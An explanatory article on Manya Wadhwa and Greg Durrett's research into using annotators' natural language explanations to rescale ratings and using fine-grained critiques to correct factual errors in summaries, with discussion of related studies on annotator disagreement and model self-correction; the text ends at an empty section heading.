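# Manya Wadhwa and Greg Durrett on natural language explanations and feedback in evaluation

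## Why people rate the same answer differently

Manya Wadhwa and Greg Durrett are computer scientists at New York University who study how to judge and correct text written by language models. Much of their joint work with Junyi Jessy Li relies on explanations, which are a sentence or two, written by a person or a model, about what is wrong with a text and why. Wadhwa began her doctorate under Durrett and Li at the University of Texas at Austin and moved to New York in August 2025, when Durrett took up a post there. She says she is interested in evaluating and improving language models on open-ended tasks, which can have several valid answers.

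### Ratings and how to compare them

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so developers pay people, called annotators, to rate what a model wrote. In evaluation, developers average the ratings to decide whether one model does better than another. To train a model on the ratings, they usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they fit a second model to predict how people would rate a text, then adjust the language model until its output gets high predicted ratings. Developers also have language models do the rating. Such an LLM judge might receive a question and two answers and return the letter of the better one. Developers usually check whether the judge is reliable by comparing its ratings with human ratings.

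A common format is the Likert rating, a choice from a few ordered labels. For an answer's completeness, the labels might be "complete", "missing minor information", "missing major information" and "missing all information". These four labels are quick to apply, but they are coarse and don't define the boundary between "minor" and "major". A rubric can define it through written rules for how many points to deduct for each kind of fault, for example 10 points out of 100 for a missing detail and 40 for a missing main cause.

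Two measures recur in this work. Kendall's tau compares order. Take every pair of answers that two people both rated, count the pairs they put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree about A and B and about A and C, but not about B and C. Tau is then (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. (Four labels produce many ties, which different versions of tau handle differently.)

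Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between a set of scores and a reference set. Scores of 80 and 60 against references of 70 and 65 are off by 10 and 5, so the MAE is 7.5. Someone who scores every answer 20 points below the reference has an MAE of 20 but a perfect tau, because the answers are still ranked in the same order.

### Different faults, or different labels for the same fault

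In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), which appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues distinguish two reasons annotators disagree. They may see different things in the text, or they may see the same thing but translate it into the label scheme differently. For example, a harsh but consistent rater may label a problem "major" when another rater would label it "minor".

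The poster that Wadhwa and colleagues made for the paper includes an example with both. The source is a news article about Sherpas, and the question is "Why was the entire climbing season in doubt?" A language model answered that the Sherpas had walked out because 16 colleagues had died in an avalanche and because they wanted better pay, treatment and benefits. Three of the five annotators responded as follows.

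| Label | Sentences the annotator listed as missing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing minor | 10, 15, 40 | The answer is correct but leaves out information that clarifies the demands |
| Missing minor | 8 | It is unknown whether the Sherpas would accept and return |
| Missing major | 11, 15 | The answer neglects important information |

The first two people both chose "missing minor", but they listed no missing sentence in common. One wanted more about the demands, and the other wanted to know how the dispute might end. The third person chose "missing major" and listed sentence 15, as did one of the first two. These two people agreed on that fault but disagreed about how much it mattered. The one who chose "missing minor" listed more missing sentences, three against two, so the label does not simply follow from the count.

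The distinction matters because combining several people's labels by vote or average, the usual remedy, treats all disagreement alike. A vote discards true observations if annotators noticed different faults. If they noticed the same fault but used the scale differently, the average depends partly on who rated the answer, and a model with lenient raters will look better than an equally good model with stricter ones.

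### The INQUISITIVE-BROAD dataset

To study the problem at scale, Wadhwa and colleagues needed several ratings of each answer, with a reason from each rater. Most datasets at the time had either multiple ratings or explanations, but not both. A well-known example is e-SNLI, a large set of written explanations for judgments about pairs of sentences. These explanations cannot show how their writers use the scale because, as Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) point out in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, people other than the labelers wrote them afterwards.

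So they built their own dataset, INQUISITIVE-BROAD. It has 78 articles and 589 questions about them, with answers from three language models and from human experts. Annotators judged only whether each answer contained all the relevant information in the article. They picked one of the four completeness labels, wrote an explanation and could list article sentences that the answer should have used. Five people judged each of the roughly 2,500 answers, for about 12,600 judgments in all.

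Questions about a document suit the purpose well. The article limits what an answer could have included, so a third party can look up sentence 15 and check whether the complaint is justified. People can still reasonably disagree, because "why" questions about news rarely have a single complete answer. They may differ, for example, on how much background a reader needs about the Sherpas' demands. Short factual answers would have produced too little disagreement to study, and if people had rated poems instead, there would have been nothing to check their explanations against.

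Wadhwa and colleagues tried out 20 workers as annotators and kept 8, who gave close to 1,600 judgments each on average. Careful selection ought to raise agreement, so the disagreement that remained is harder to attribute to careless work.

Annotators disagreed a good deal. Fleiss' kappa, which measures how often several raters choose the same label beyond what chance would produce, was 0.328. It is the observed rate of agreement minus the rate expected by chance, divided by the largest possible gain over chance. Raters who agree 60% of the time when chance would produce 40% have a kappa of 0.33. Kappa is a strict measure for ordered labels because it treats a mismatch between "complete" and "missing minor" as just as bad as one between "complete" and "missing all". But Kendall's tau, which does take order into account, was 0.325. Leaving ties aside, this means two annotators put about two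 in three pairs of answers in the same order, compared with one in two by chance.

Some of the disagreement comes from leniency. On one set of answers, one annotator marked 69% complete and another marked 43%. But if annotators differed only in how strict they were, they would still mostly agree on which answers were worse, and tau would be high. A tau near a third suggests that they also saw different faults or applied their own standards unevenly from one answer to the next, though ties may lower the figure somewhat. The more lenient annotator may have overlooked missing information, or may have noticed it and thought it too minor to mention. The labels would be the same either way, so only the written reasons can help show which happened.

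An independent judge read 630 of the explanations that annotators gave for their ratings and found 87% of them plausible, with rates for individual annotators ranging from 74% to 94%. That is good for paid annotation, but about 80 explanations still failed the check, and any method that uses the explanations will take in those errors. Even a plausible explanation may not be the reason the annotator chose the label. People can pick a label on a general impression and then, when the form asks for a reason, find a real gap in the answer to cite.

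In Wadhwa and colleagues' explanation-based rescaling, a language model turns a label and its explanation into a score from 0 to 100.

### Labels and reasons in later studies

Researchers have since directly measured how often labels and reasons diverge in natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a person reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

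Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, used two datasets in which each person gave both a label and an explanation. LiveNLI has 1,404 explanations for 122 items, and VariErr has 1,933 for 500. A trained annotator sorted every explanation into one of eight kinds of reasoning, such as pointing out that the premise never mentions something or drawing on world knowledge. A second annotator independently sorted 100 explanations from each dataset and largely agreed with the first (Cohen's kappa was 0.83 and 0.79).

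They then looked at groups of four people who had judged the same items. Even when all four chose the same label, their explanations sometimes used different kinds of reasoning. In LiveNLI, all four agreed on only 22% of items. Their kinds of reasoning matched in 62% of pairs on those items and 60% on items where they split two against two, so there was almost no link between agreeing on a label and having the same sort of reason. The link was clearer in VariErr, where all four agreed on 44% of items. There, the reasoning matched in 76% of pairs under full agreement and 56% under an even split.

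One item in LiveNLI has both patterns, much as the Sherpa question does. In the premise, an author began with hunches about what can go wrong in agency management and about what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches were not realistic. One person chose neutral because the text doesn't indicate whether they were realistic. Another chose contradiction for nearly the same reason, that the text does not state that the hunches were unrealistic. A third also chose contradiction, but reasoned that the author had evidence for the hunches. A tally of labels would group the last two together and would not show that the first two read the text the same way.

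In both collections, Hong and colleagues found that people who reasoned alike were more likely to share a label than people who shared a label were to reason alike. This is encouraging for inferring a judgment from its explanation. But the categories of reasoning are broad. "The text does not mention it" covers many omissions, so two people in that category may still have different faults in mind.

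Riedler and colleagues had the same five people judge 225 hypotheses twice, first against a photograph's caption and later against the photograph. This gave 2,250 labels, each with an explanation and a confidence score. When people saw the photograph instead of the caption, disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero.

For the 170 items where the pattern of disagreement had shifted, they compared each person's two explanations, 850 pairs in all. Both the label and the reason changed in 414 pairs, and both stayed the same in 234. In most of the rest, 157 pairs, the person kept the label but gave a new reason for it. So when people kept their label, they gave a new reason about 40% of the time. That share would be lower in ordinary rating work, because the new evidence prompted people to reconsider and the comparison left out items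 where the pattern of disagreement had not changed.

People were only a little less confident in their ratings when they disagreed, which suggests that disagreement is not mostly guesswork. They rated their own confidence at about 4.7 out of 6 on items that split three against two, compared with 5.4 on unanimous items.

If disagreement comes from settled habits, those habits should appear consistently in the same person's work. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, using the four annotators of VariErr. Pairwise agreement on labels among these annotators was in the same low range as in INQUISITIVE-BROAD (Cohen's kappa from 0.31 to 0.41 in VariErr). The researchers converted each label and explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, removed the part that reflected the sentences being judged, and trained a classifier to identify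 the annotator. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person.

People do annotate in recognisable ways, but partly because of their prose style. Simple features such as length and vocabulary were enough to identify the annotator from one annotation 50.2% of the time, and writing long sentences doesn't show that someone applies a strict standard. All three studies also share authors, and two of them use VariErr, so they are not independent confirmations. Their labels also don't form a quality scale, since "neutral" is not a milder form of "contradiction" in the way that "missing minor" is a milder form of "missing major".

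Since annotators' habits are stable, a developer could work out how lenient each one is on average and adjust their ratings accordingly, which would be simpler than reading explanations. This would remove much of a steady gap like the one between 69% and 43%. It wouldn't help with the Sherpa answer, which two people rated "missing minor" because of different omissions. The adjustment moves all of one person's "missing minor" ratings by the same amount, whatever the answer left out.

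## Turning a rating and its explanation into a score

Explanation-based rescaling (EBR), the method in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, scores each judgment individually, based on what the annotator wrote about that answer, rather than adjusting for average leniency.

### How the method works

Let r be the rating that an annotator chose and e the explanation. EBR produces a new score

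s′ = f(r, e),

where s′ is a number from 0 to 100. The function f is a prompt to a language model, here the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The prompt contains the article, the rating, the explanation, any sentences that the annotator marked as missing, and a rubric with five rules for deducting points. GPT-4 works out which rules the annotator's complaint falls under and returns a score.

For the question about the Sherpas, a made-up rule that deducts 10 points for each missing detail would turn the two "missing minor" judgments, which list three sentences and one sentence, into scores of 70 and 90. The annotator who chose "missing major" complained only that the answer neglected important information, which doesn't match any rule by itself. GPT-4 has to look up the two sentences the annotator listed and decide how serious the omission is, so its own reading of the article can affect a score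 that is supposed to represent the annotator's view.

An ordinary LLM judge assesses an answer's quality itself, whereas in EBR a person has already found the fault and the model only decides how much it should lower the score. If the annotator missed a fault, the score should not reflect it. Errors in the explanations also carry over into the score, because EBR has no step to filter them out. Roughly one in eight explanations failed the plausibility check on INQUISITIVE-BROAD.

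Wadhwa and colleagues wrote the rubric after the annotators had finished, using 20 of the annotations as a guide. A developer who later decides that missing background should lower the score less can therefore edit one rule and rerun the model without paying anyone to annotate again. But the annotators did not know which distinctions would matter in the rubric. Someone who wrote "important information was neglected" might have been more specific if they had known that the score would depend on it.

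EBR rescales only the two middle labels and keeps "complete" and "missing all" at the ends of the scale, 100 and 0. This is reasonable, because an annotator who thinks nothing is missing has no fault to describe.

### Testing the scores

Wadhwa and colleagues had three trained people score 145 of the judgments with the same rubric to see whether GPT-4 applied it as people would. Each judgment's reference score is the average of the three scores. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) of four methods against these references.

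| Method | What sets the score | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| EBR | Label, explanation and rubric | 8.1 |
| Average EBR score for each label | Label | 8.4 |
| Fixed value for each label | Label | 10.1 |
| EBR without the rubric | Label and explanation | 12.9 |

The fixed values were 70 for "missing minor" and 30 for "missing major". Wadhwa and colleagues' poster also reports that simple heuristics, such as counting the sentences marked missing, had high error and correlated poorly with the references. This is consistent with the Sherpa judgments, where the count did not determine the label.

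All the errors in the table are smaller than they would be on only the judgments that EBR rescales. EBR doesn't rescale the 40 of the 145 judgments that have one of the two extreme labels. If those 40 contribute no error, EBR is off by about 11.2 points on the other 105, and the fixed values are off by about 13.9.

GPT-4 did much better with the rubric. Without it, GPT-4 did worse than the fixed values, even though it could read the explanations and the fixed values don't depend on them. But the design of the comparison favours the rubric, because the people who set the reference scores were using it. A model without the rubric has to guess how many points those people would deduct for a missing detail. The result shows that GPT-4 can follow the rubric's rules and doesn't arrive at the same scale without them, but it doesn't show that they were the right rules.

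For the same reason, the test does not fully support the poster's broader claim that the rescaled score reflects the annotator's "true" assessment. The reference scores are based on how three other people interpreted the annotator's words. If an annotator thought an answer was poor but wrote only a mild complaint, the reference score would be high, and EBR would look accurate for matching it. Checking the broader claim would require asking annotators to score the answers themselves under the rubric, preferably some time after writing their explanations.

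### How much the individual explanations add

Wadhwa and colleagues describe EBR as consistently the best of the methods they compared. It has the lowest overall error, but the method in the second row of the table comes within 0.3 of it, with an error of 8.4. That method gives every "missing minor" judgment the average EBR score for that label, and does the same for "missing major", so two judgments with the same label always get the same score, regardless of their explanations.

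EBR beats the fixed values by 2.0 points, and 1.7 of those come from choosing better values for the two labels. A developer could get most of that gain without a language model by having people score a small sample of judgments with the rubric and averaging the results. The individual explanations add the remaining 0.3 points. Over 145 judgments, that totals about 44 points, so two or three badly scored judgments could cancel it out.

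On "missing major", EBR had an error of 14.4, higher than the 12.8 for the fixed value of 30. EBR and the fixed values treat the extreme labels the same way, so EBR's overall lead must come entirely from "missing minor".

The averages can't put judgments with the same label in order. Kendall's tau is the better measure of how well a method does this. Within "missing minor", tau between EBR and the reference scores was 0.45. Leaving ties aside, EBR put about 72% of pairs in the same order as the references, compared with 50% by chance. Neither of the methods that use only the label can match this. Within "missing major", tau was 0.20, or about 60% of pairs, and the result was not statistically significant.

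EBR can't be expected to match the reference scores perfectly, because the three people who set them did not always agree. One reference score, for example, is 26.67, which can't be the average of three identical whole numbers. Where the three differ, part of the gap between EBR and their average reflects uncertainty about what the rubric requires, and a better model would not remove that part.

The evidence supports using EBR to separate mild omissions from slightly worse ones, but gives no good reason to prefer it to a constant for answers with serious omissions.

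### A worked example

The appendix to *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* includes five judgments from a question about inflation. One annotator chose "missing minor" and the other four chose "missing major".

| Label | EBR | Fixed value | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing major | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Missing minor | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Missing major | 30 | 30 | 26.67 |
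| Missing major | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Missing major | 50 | 30 | 23.33 |

EBR matches the reference exactly on the "missing minor" judgment, where the fixed value is 10 points too low. On the other four judgments, EBR is off by 5, 3.33, 10 and 26.67 points. The mean error over all five is 9.0 for EBR and 5.0 for the fixed values.

Most of EBR's disagreement with the references comes from the last row. The three trained people gave this judgment the lowest score of the five, while EBR gave it the highest score of the four "missing major" judgments. Those four judgments form six pairs. EBR puts two pairs in the same order as the references and three in the opposite order, and it gives the judgments in the sixth pair equal scores.

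All five EBR scores are at or above their references. If a developer averaged the judgments to grade the answer, the grade would be 48 with EBR, 38 with the fixed values and 39 with the references. Averaging over annotators does not cancel errors that go in one direction, so they matter more here than their size suggests. Five judgments are too few to show whether GPT-4 is too lenient in general.

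In the second worked example in the appendix, the fixed values again did better, with an error of about 7.3 against 8.3, but they did worse overall on the full sample of 145. The two examples still illustrate the weakness on "missing major" and show that a score specific to one explanation can be further off than a constant.

### Agreement after rescaling

Rescaling with a common rubric left agreement between annotators largely unchanged. This may be surprising if part of their disagreement comes from using the labels differently. Wadhwa and colleagues say they set out to preserve subjectivity rather than remove it. If two people noticed different omissions in the Sherpa answer, their scores should still differ.

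The reply is fair, but it makes the result hard to interpret. Agreement would stay the same if EBR corrected differences in how raters use the scale but most of the disagreement had other causes, or if EBR corrected very little. Rank correlation can't easily distinguish these cases because it ignores a rater's consistent leniency.

A more direct test would compare annotators who made the same complaint under different labels. If EBR works as intended, their scores should be closer together than if each label had a fixed value, and the scores of annotators who made different complaints under the same label should be further apart. The first effect could be weakened because GPT-4 sees the rating as well as the explanation, so the word "major" may lower the score even when the complaint is mild.

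The experiments also cover only one task, answering questions about an article, and one quality, completeness. Completeness suits a rubric of deductions because people can point to omissions and count them. An annotator who finds an answer dull or badly organised may not be able to name separate faults, and it is less obvious how many points to deduct for each.

### Use in training

Wadhwa and colleagues' poster gives "fine-grained rewards for RLHF" as one reason for wanting numeric scores. The idea is plausible because two answers often get the same label when there are only four. If both are labeled "missing minor", a model that learns to predict human ratings gets no information about which is better. EBR would rank many of these pairs.

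The paper did not test this use. The results within labels suggest the benefit would be uneven, since the added orderings would agree with the references about 72% of the time for "missing minor" and 60% for "missing major". To test it, a developer would have to train one reward model on the original ratings and another on the rescaled scores, then compare the language models that result. Any leniency in EBR would matter in that comparison, because training pushes a model towards whatever earns high scores, including answers whose omissions are penalized too lightly.

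### Whether 0 to 100 was a good choice

A scale with 101 values allows fine distinctions between judgments, but a language model may not use it as people do. Two studies from 2026 are relevant, although both had models score texts directly rather than convert an annotator's explanation into a score.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They compared the students' average with the models' average using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). This measure treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and random error. It is then, roughly, the share of the variation that comes from the items:

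ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + error variance).

Unlike tau, the ICC falls if the models score everything 20 points too high. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on the 0–100 scale that EBR uses, and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale.

The best scale varied with the material. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each. The two closest to judging written answers were SummEval (summaries) and MT-Bench (open-ended questions). On SummEval, 0–100 did nearly as well as 0–5 (0.567 and 0.582). On MT-Bench, 0–100 did worst of the three scales, at 0.470 against 0.570 for 0–10. With 25 items per benchmark, these differences are only suggestive. Li and colleagues also allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5. Their results therefore compare ranges of numbers and don't show that coarse scores are better than fine ones.

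The choice of model mattered more than the choice of scale. On the 0–100 scale, agreement with the students was 0.810 for GPT-4o and 0.624 for DeepSeek-v3.2. This is some evidence that EBR's errors depend on the 2023 model that produced them, and that a newer model might apply the same rubric more accurately.

In a second study, *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) tested how much a model's scores depend on the scale itself. They had five recent models score 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on 16 scales, then compared scales that differed in only one feature: the number of points, whether the model could use fractions, or whether the scale included negative numbers. After they converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1, changing one feature moved a score by about 0.10 on average. It also moved about 20% of texts between the low, middle and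 high thirds of that range.

A shift of 0.10 would be 10 points on EBR's scale, five times EBR's lead over the fixed values. This doesn't undermine the comparison in the original test, because GPT-4 and the three trained people used the same scale. But it means a developer should not compare EBR scores with a model's scores on another scale, even after converting both to the same range.

Jo and colleagues found that a rubric did not help, since scores moved almost exactly as much with one as without. This is compatible with the large benefit of the rubric in EBR, because a rubric can bring a model closer to people who use the same scale without making its scores carry over to another scale. The rubrics also differed in that Jo and colleagues' asked the model to score several aspects of a text and then form an overall judgment, while EBR's sets the number of points to deduct, which ties the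 score to the scale more firmly.

Finer scales did have one advantage, in that switching between whole numbers and fractions moved scores less, by 0.078 on 21-point scales compared with 0.146 on 3-point scales. Jo and colleagues did not test scales with more than 21 points, so we can't be confident that the result extends to a 0–100 scale.

EBR may not use much of that range in practice. In the inflation example, all five EBR scores are multiples of ten, so a scale from 0 to 10 could have expressed them. Dividing each deduction in the rubric by ten and running the method again would show whether the longer scale has any effect. If GPT-4 is only applying the rules, the new scores should be a tenth of the old ones.

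## Correcting factual errors with written feedback

EBR turns explanations into scores. In their next project, Wadhwa, Li and Durrett used explanations to correct text. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Detect, Critique, Refine (DCR). One model finds the faulty sentences in a summary, another writes down what is wrong with each, and a third edits the summary. A claim counts as an error if the source document doesn't support it, even if it is true.

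### The three steps

One of the test summaries is about a dispute over California's high school exit exam. Its second sentence ends by claiming that the exam "has caused controversy since its implementation in 2005", but the source never gives the year.

In the Detect step, MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model from Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), classifies each sentence of the summary as supported by the source or not. If it flags nothing, DCR returns the summary unchanged.

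In the critique step, a language model receives the source, the summary and one flagged sentence. It identifies the faulty words, explains why they are wrong and suggests a fix. In the exit exam example, a fine-tuned Llama 3 identified "since its implementation in 2005", wrote that the document doesn't specify the year, and suggested "since its implementation".

In the **refine** step, another model receives the source, the summary and all the critiques, with an instruction to change as little as possible. Having all the critiques at once helps it keep the summary coherent. In this example, it only has to delete "in 2005".

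In symbols, for a summary r of document D with sentences sᵢ, the set of critiques is

F = { critique(sᵢ, r, D) : detect(sᵢ, r, D) = 1 },

and the corrected summary is refine(F, r, D).

The critique of the exit-exam summary is incomplete. It mentions only the year, but a person who checked the same sentence also objected to the claim that the exam had been controversial ever since. The edit would therefore leave that unsupported claim in the summary.

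### Training small models on GPT-4's critiques

GPT-4 can write critiques and make edits from a prompt alone. To get smaller models to do the same, Wadhwa and colleagues had GPT-4 produce examples for them to imitate. They gave it summaries that MiniCheck had flagged, along with a list of seven kinds of error, such as stating an opinion as fact or linking an event to the wrong person. For each error, GPT-4 returned the faulty words, the kind of error, an explanation and a fix, and a template turned these into ordinary sentences. GPT-4 then edited each summary to follow its own critique.

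They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on these examples, some to critique and others to edit. The training summaries for DCR all contained flagged errors, so its critique models never had to learn when to answer "no error".

### DCR against simpler pipelines

The test used 267 summaries of broadcast interviews from MediaSum, averaging about 50 words, and 272 summaries from UltraChat, averaging about 230 words. Wadhwa and colleagues compared DCR with three shorter pipelines. The first, direct revision, gives a model a general instruction to fix any inconsistencies. The second adds a critic but no detector, so the critic reads every sentence. The third uses the detector and then revises without a critique.

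They measured the results in four ways. GPT-4 scored the factual accuracy of each summary from 1 to 5 before and after editing, and compared the two versions side by side. AlignScore, a separate small model, rated from 0 to 1 how well each summary matched its source. For the two pipelines with a detector, they counted how many more summaries passed MiniCheck after editing. The table shows the average change in the GPT-4 score.

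| Pipeline | Llama 3, MediaSum | Llama 3, UltraChat | GPT-4, MediaSum | GPT-4, UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct revision | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Critique, then edit | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Detect, then revise | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| DCR | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

With the fine-tuned Llama 3, DCR clearly outperformed direct revision on MediaSum. On UltraChat its score gain was no larger, but it did better on the other measures. In GPT-4's side-by-side comparison, for instance, DCR improved 14% of UltraChat summaries and made 4% worse, while direct revision improved 6% and made almost none worse. Llama 2 did less well, and its DCR edits lowered the average UltraChat score by 0.10.

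When GPT-4 ran the pipelines itself, DCR scored about the same as the two-step pipelines on MediaSum and slightly lower than the one without a detector on UltraChat. The MediaSum scores leave little room for a difference to show, because the original summaries already averaged about 4.5 out of 5 and all three pipelines raised them to between 4.94 and 4.97.

Small gaps in the table also mean little because GPT-4 did not score consistently. It rescored the same original summaries for each pipeline, and their average score ranged from 4.44 to 4.49 on MediaSum and from 4.46 to 4.54 on UltraChat. The lead of 0.13 for Llama 3 on MediaSum is well above this variation, but the difference between 0.53 and 0.49 for GPT-4 is not.

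### What the detector adds and what it costs

People had already marked the faulty sentences in the MediaSum summaries and explained what was wrong with them. Wadhwa and colleagues used GPT-4 to check whether each model's critique described the same error as the human explanation.

| Critic | Detector | Same error | Different error | No error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | No | 1% | 0% | 99% |
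| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | Yes | 58% | 6% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | No | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 61% | 1% | 38% |

Without a detector, the fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 critics both answered "no error" for nearly every sentence that people had marked wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues had trained them on an even mix of correct and faulty sentences, and they attribute the failure to the models learning the easier answer. This failure explains the gain of only 0.04 in the earlier table. It also makes that pipeline a weak baseline, since a different mix of training examples might have produced a working critic.

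MiniCheck finds 64% of the sentences that people marked wrong, so DCR misses the rest whichever critic it uses. The fine-tuned Llama 3 identified the right error in 58 of the 64 faulty sentences that reached it. By this measure, the detector makes GPT-4, which can find many errors unaided, perform worse, cutting its matches from 76% to 61%.

But GPT-4 also edited far more without the detector. It changed 92% of the MediaSum summaries, compared with 49% with DCR, although about 57% of all the summaries were already correct. The extra edits seldom made the facts worse, since GPT-4 as judge preferred the original in only about 1% of cases. Still, they conflict with the aim of leaving correct text alone, and a developer who needs to preserve approved wording might accept some missed errors to avoid the extra edits.

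MiniCheck also raises many false alarms. People had marked only 54% of the sentences it flagged as containing errors. The critic is prompted to explain the inconsistency in the sentence, which can lead it to find a fault even when there is none. In a manual check of 50 critiques per model, GPT-4 recommended no change in 20%, compared with 2% for the fine-tuned Llama 3 and 4% for Llama 2, so GPT-4 may have been rejecting some of the false alarms.

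### What belongs in a critique

To test whether the explanation matters, Wadhwa and colleagues trained another Llama 3 critic to identify only the faulty words. An ordinary Llama 3 then edited the text using either the faulty words alone or the full critique. On MediaSum, the GPT-4 score rose by 0.19 with the faulty words alone and by 0.39 with the full critique. On UltraChat, the gains were 0.04 and 0.19.

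So an editor benefits from more than a pointer to the error. But a full critique contains both a reason and a suggested replacement, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. In one summary about Iran's Quds Force, the editor pasted in the suggested replacement word for word, which it could have done without reading the reason. Testing feedback with the replacement but no reason would show how much the reason contributes.

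In a separate manual check of 50 edited summaries per model, GPT-4's edits followed 92% of the points in the critiques, compared with 96% for the fine-tuned Llama 3 and 69% for Llama 2. But an edit can follow a critique without correcting the error. One summary described a postal worker's positive anthrax test as "one of over 40 cases nationwide". The critique correctly objected that the document gives no such number, but then suggested changing the phrase to "over 40 cases nationwide". The editor made that change, which left the unsupported number in. For a summary about three missing sailors, the critic suggested only adding "the" before the name of a squadron.

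### How far to trust the measurements

All four measures are automatic, and two of the models used for them also had other roles. GPT-4 wrote the critiques and edits used to train the Llama models, then judged their output using the same list of seven error types. A model trained to fix what GPT-4 labels an error has an advantage when GPT-4 is the judge. The fine-tuned versions of the simpler pipelines were also trained on GPT-4's edits, so this advantage should affect absolute scores more than the comparison between pipelines.

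MiniCheck affects the comparison because it both flags sentences for DCR and judges the edited summaries. In DCR, the editor receives a critique of each flagged sentence, whereas without critiques it is told only that something in the summary is wrong. When GPT-4 edited the UltraChat summaries, the share that passed MiniCheck rose by 22.8 percentage points with DCR and 5.5 without critiques, but the GPT-4 score rose slightly less with DCR.

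AlignScore is the most useful check because it was used for nothing else. With the fine-tuned Llama 3, DCR raised AlignScore by 0.08 on MediaSum and 0.06 on UltraChat, while the other pipelines raised it by at most 0.05 and 0.02, respectively. With GPT-4, DCR matched or scored slightly below the best two-step pipeline. These results support the claim that DCR helps small models but give no reason to prefer it for GPT-4.

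None of the measures penalises an edit for removing accurate information. The fine-tuned Llama 3 shortened the UltraChat summaries it edited from an average of about 234 words to 198. Some of the lost text was presumably wrong, but cutting text is an easy way to make a summary more accurate and can leave it less complete.

Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that DCR needs a mostly objective standard of correctness and a reliable detector, which may not exist for qualities other than factual accuracy. A detector can't sort sentences into right and wrong if readers disagree about what counts as wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues also note the overhead of the extra steps, the similarity between the training and test documents, and the restriction to English.

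### Self-correction and supplied feedback

DCR separates finding an error from fixing it, and later studies have measured how well models do each. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten requirements for a good answer. The models had five turns, including the first answer, to meet every requirement. In one condition they revised without help, and in the other they were told after each turn which requirements they had failed.

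| Model | First answer | After revising alone | After revising with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The larger models could fix nearly everything once they knew what was missing, but they seldom identified it themselves. When Lee and colleagues supplied only half the requirements as feedback, models met those but still struggled with the rest, much as DCR leaves undetected errors in place. The gap probably overstates how hard it is to find factual errors in a summary, because a model checking a summary already has the source, whereas the checklists give a model new information about what a good answer contains.

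Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) ran a closer test in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They inserted an error into otherwise good answers, for example by swapping a name or reversing a cause and its effect, and asked models to improve them. Feedback raised the share of answers repaired from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 43% to 78% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The same version of Gemini had inserted the errors, which may have made them easier for it to find. Even so, the weaker model gained more from help, as in DCR's results.

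Other evidence on self-correction is mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains both when models revise alone and when they correct with outside resources, though the gains with outside resources are steadier. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), most models were worse at correcting errors in their own output than the same errors presented as someone else's. This is a reason to have a separate model do the checking.

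*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides the task into detecting, locating and correcting errors, much as DCR does. On maths problems, all three tested models were worse at correcting an error when given a hint about its location. The hints came from another model call, so some may have pointed to the wrong step. The result still fits the finding that location alone is poor feedback.

Models differ greatly in whether they act on good feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at questions, with feedback from a model that could see the right answer. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped improving before it reached the accuracy the feedback should have allowed, mostly because it failed to incorporate clear and accurate feedback.

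By the following year, the best models had largely overcome this on simpler tasks. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues had a program check texts for requirements such as an exact word count and report every remaining violation. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, while twelve smaller models averaged 39%. But the program's reports were always right, so the models never had to assess whether they were correct, whereas an editor in DCR sometimes receives a critique of a correct sentence.

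Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that language models can overlook corrections when judging revisions. They selected pairs of revisions in which only the one made with feedback had fixed the inserted error. When Gemini 3 Flash had written both revisions, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected one 55% of the time, compared with 81% when Qwen3-8B had written them. DCR's evaluation also used a language model to compare versions, so it may have missed some corrections, particularly of subtle errors.

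### Whether stronger models need separate steps

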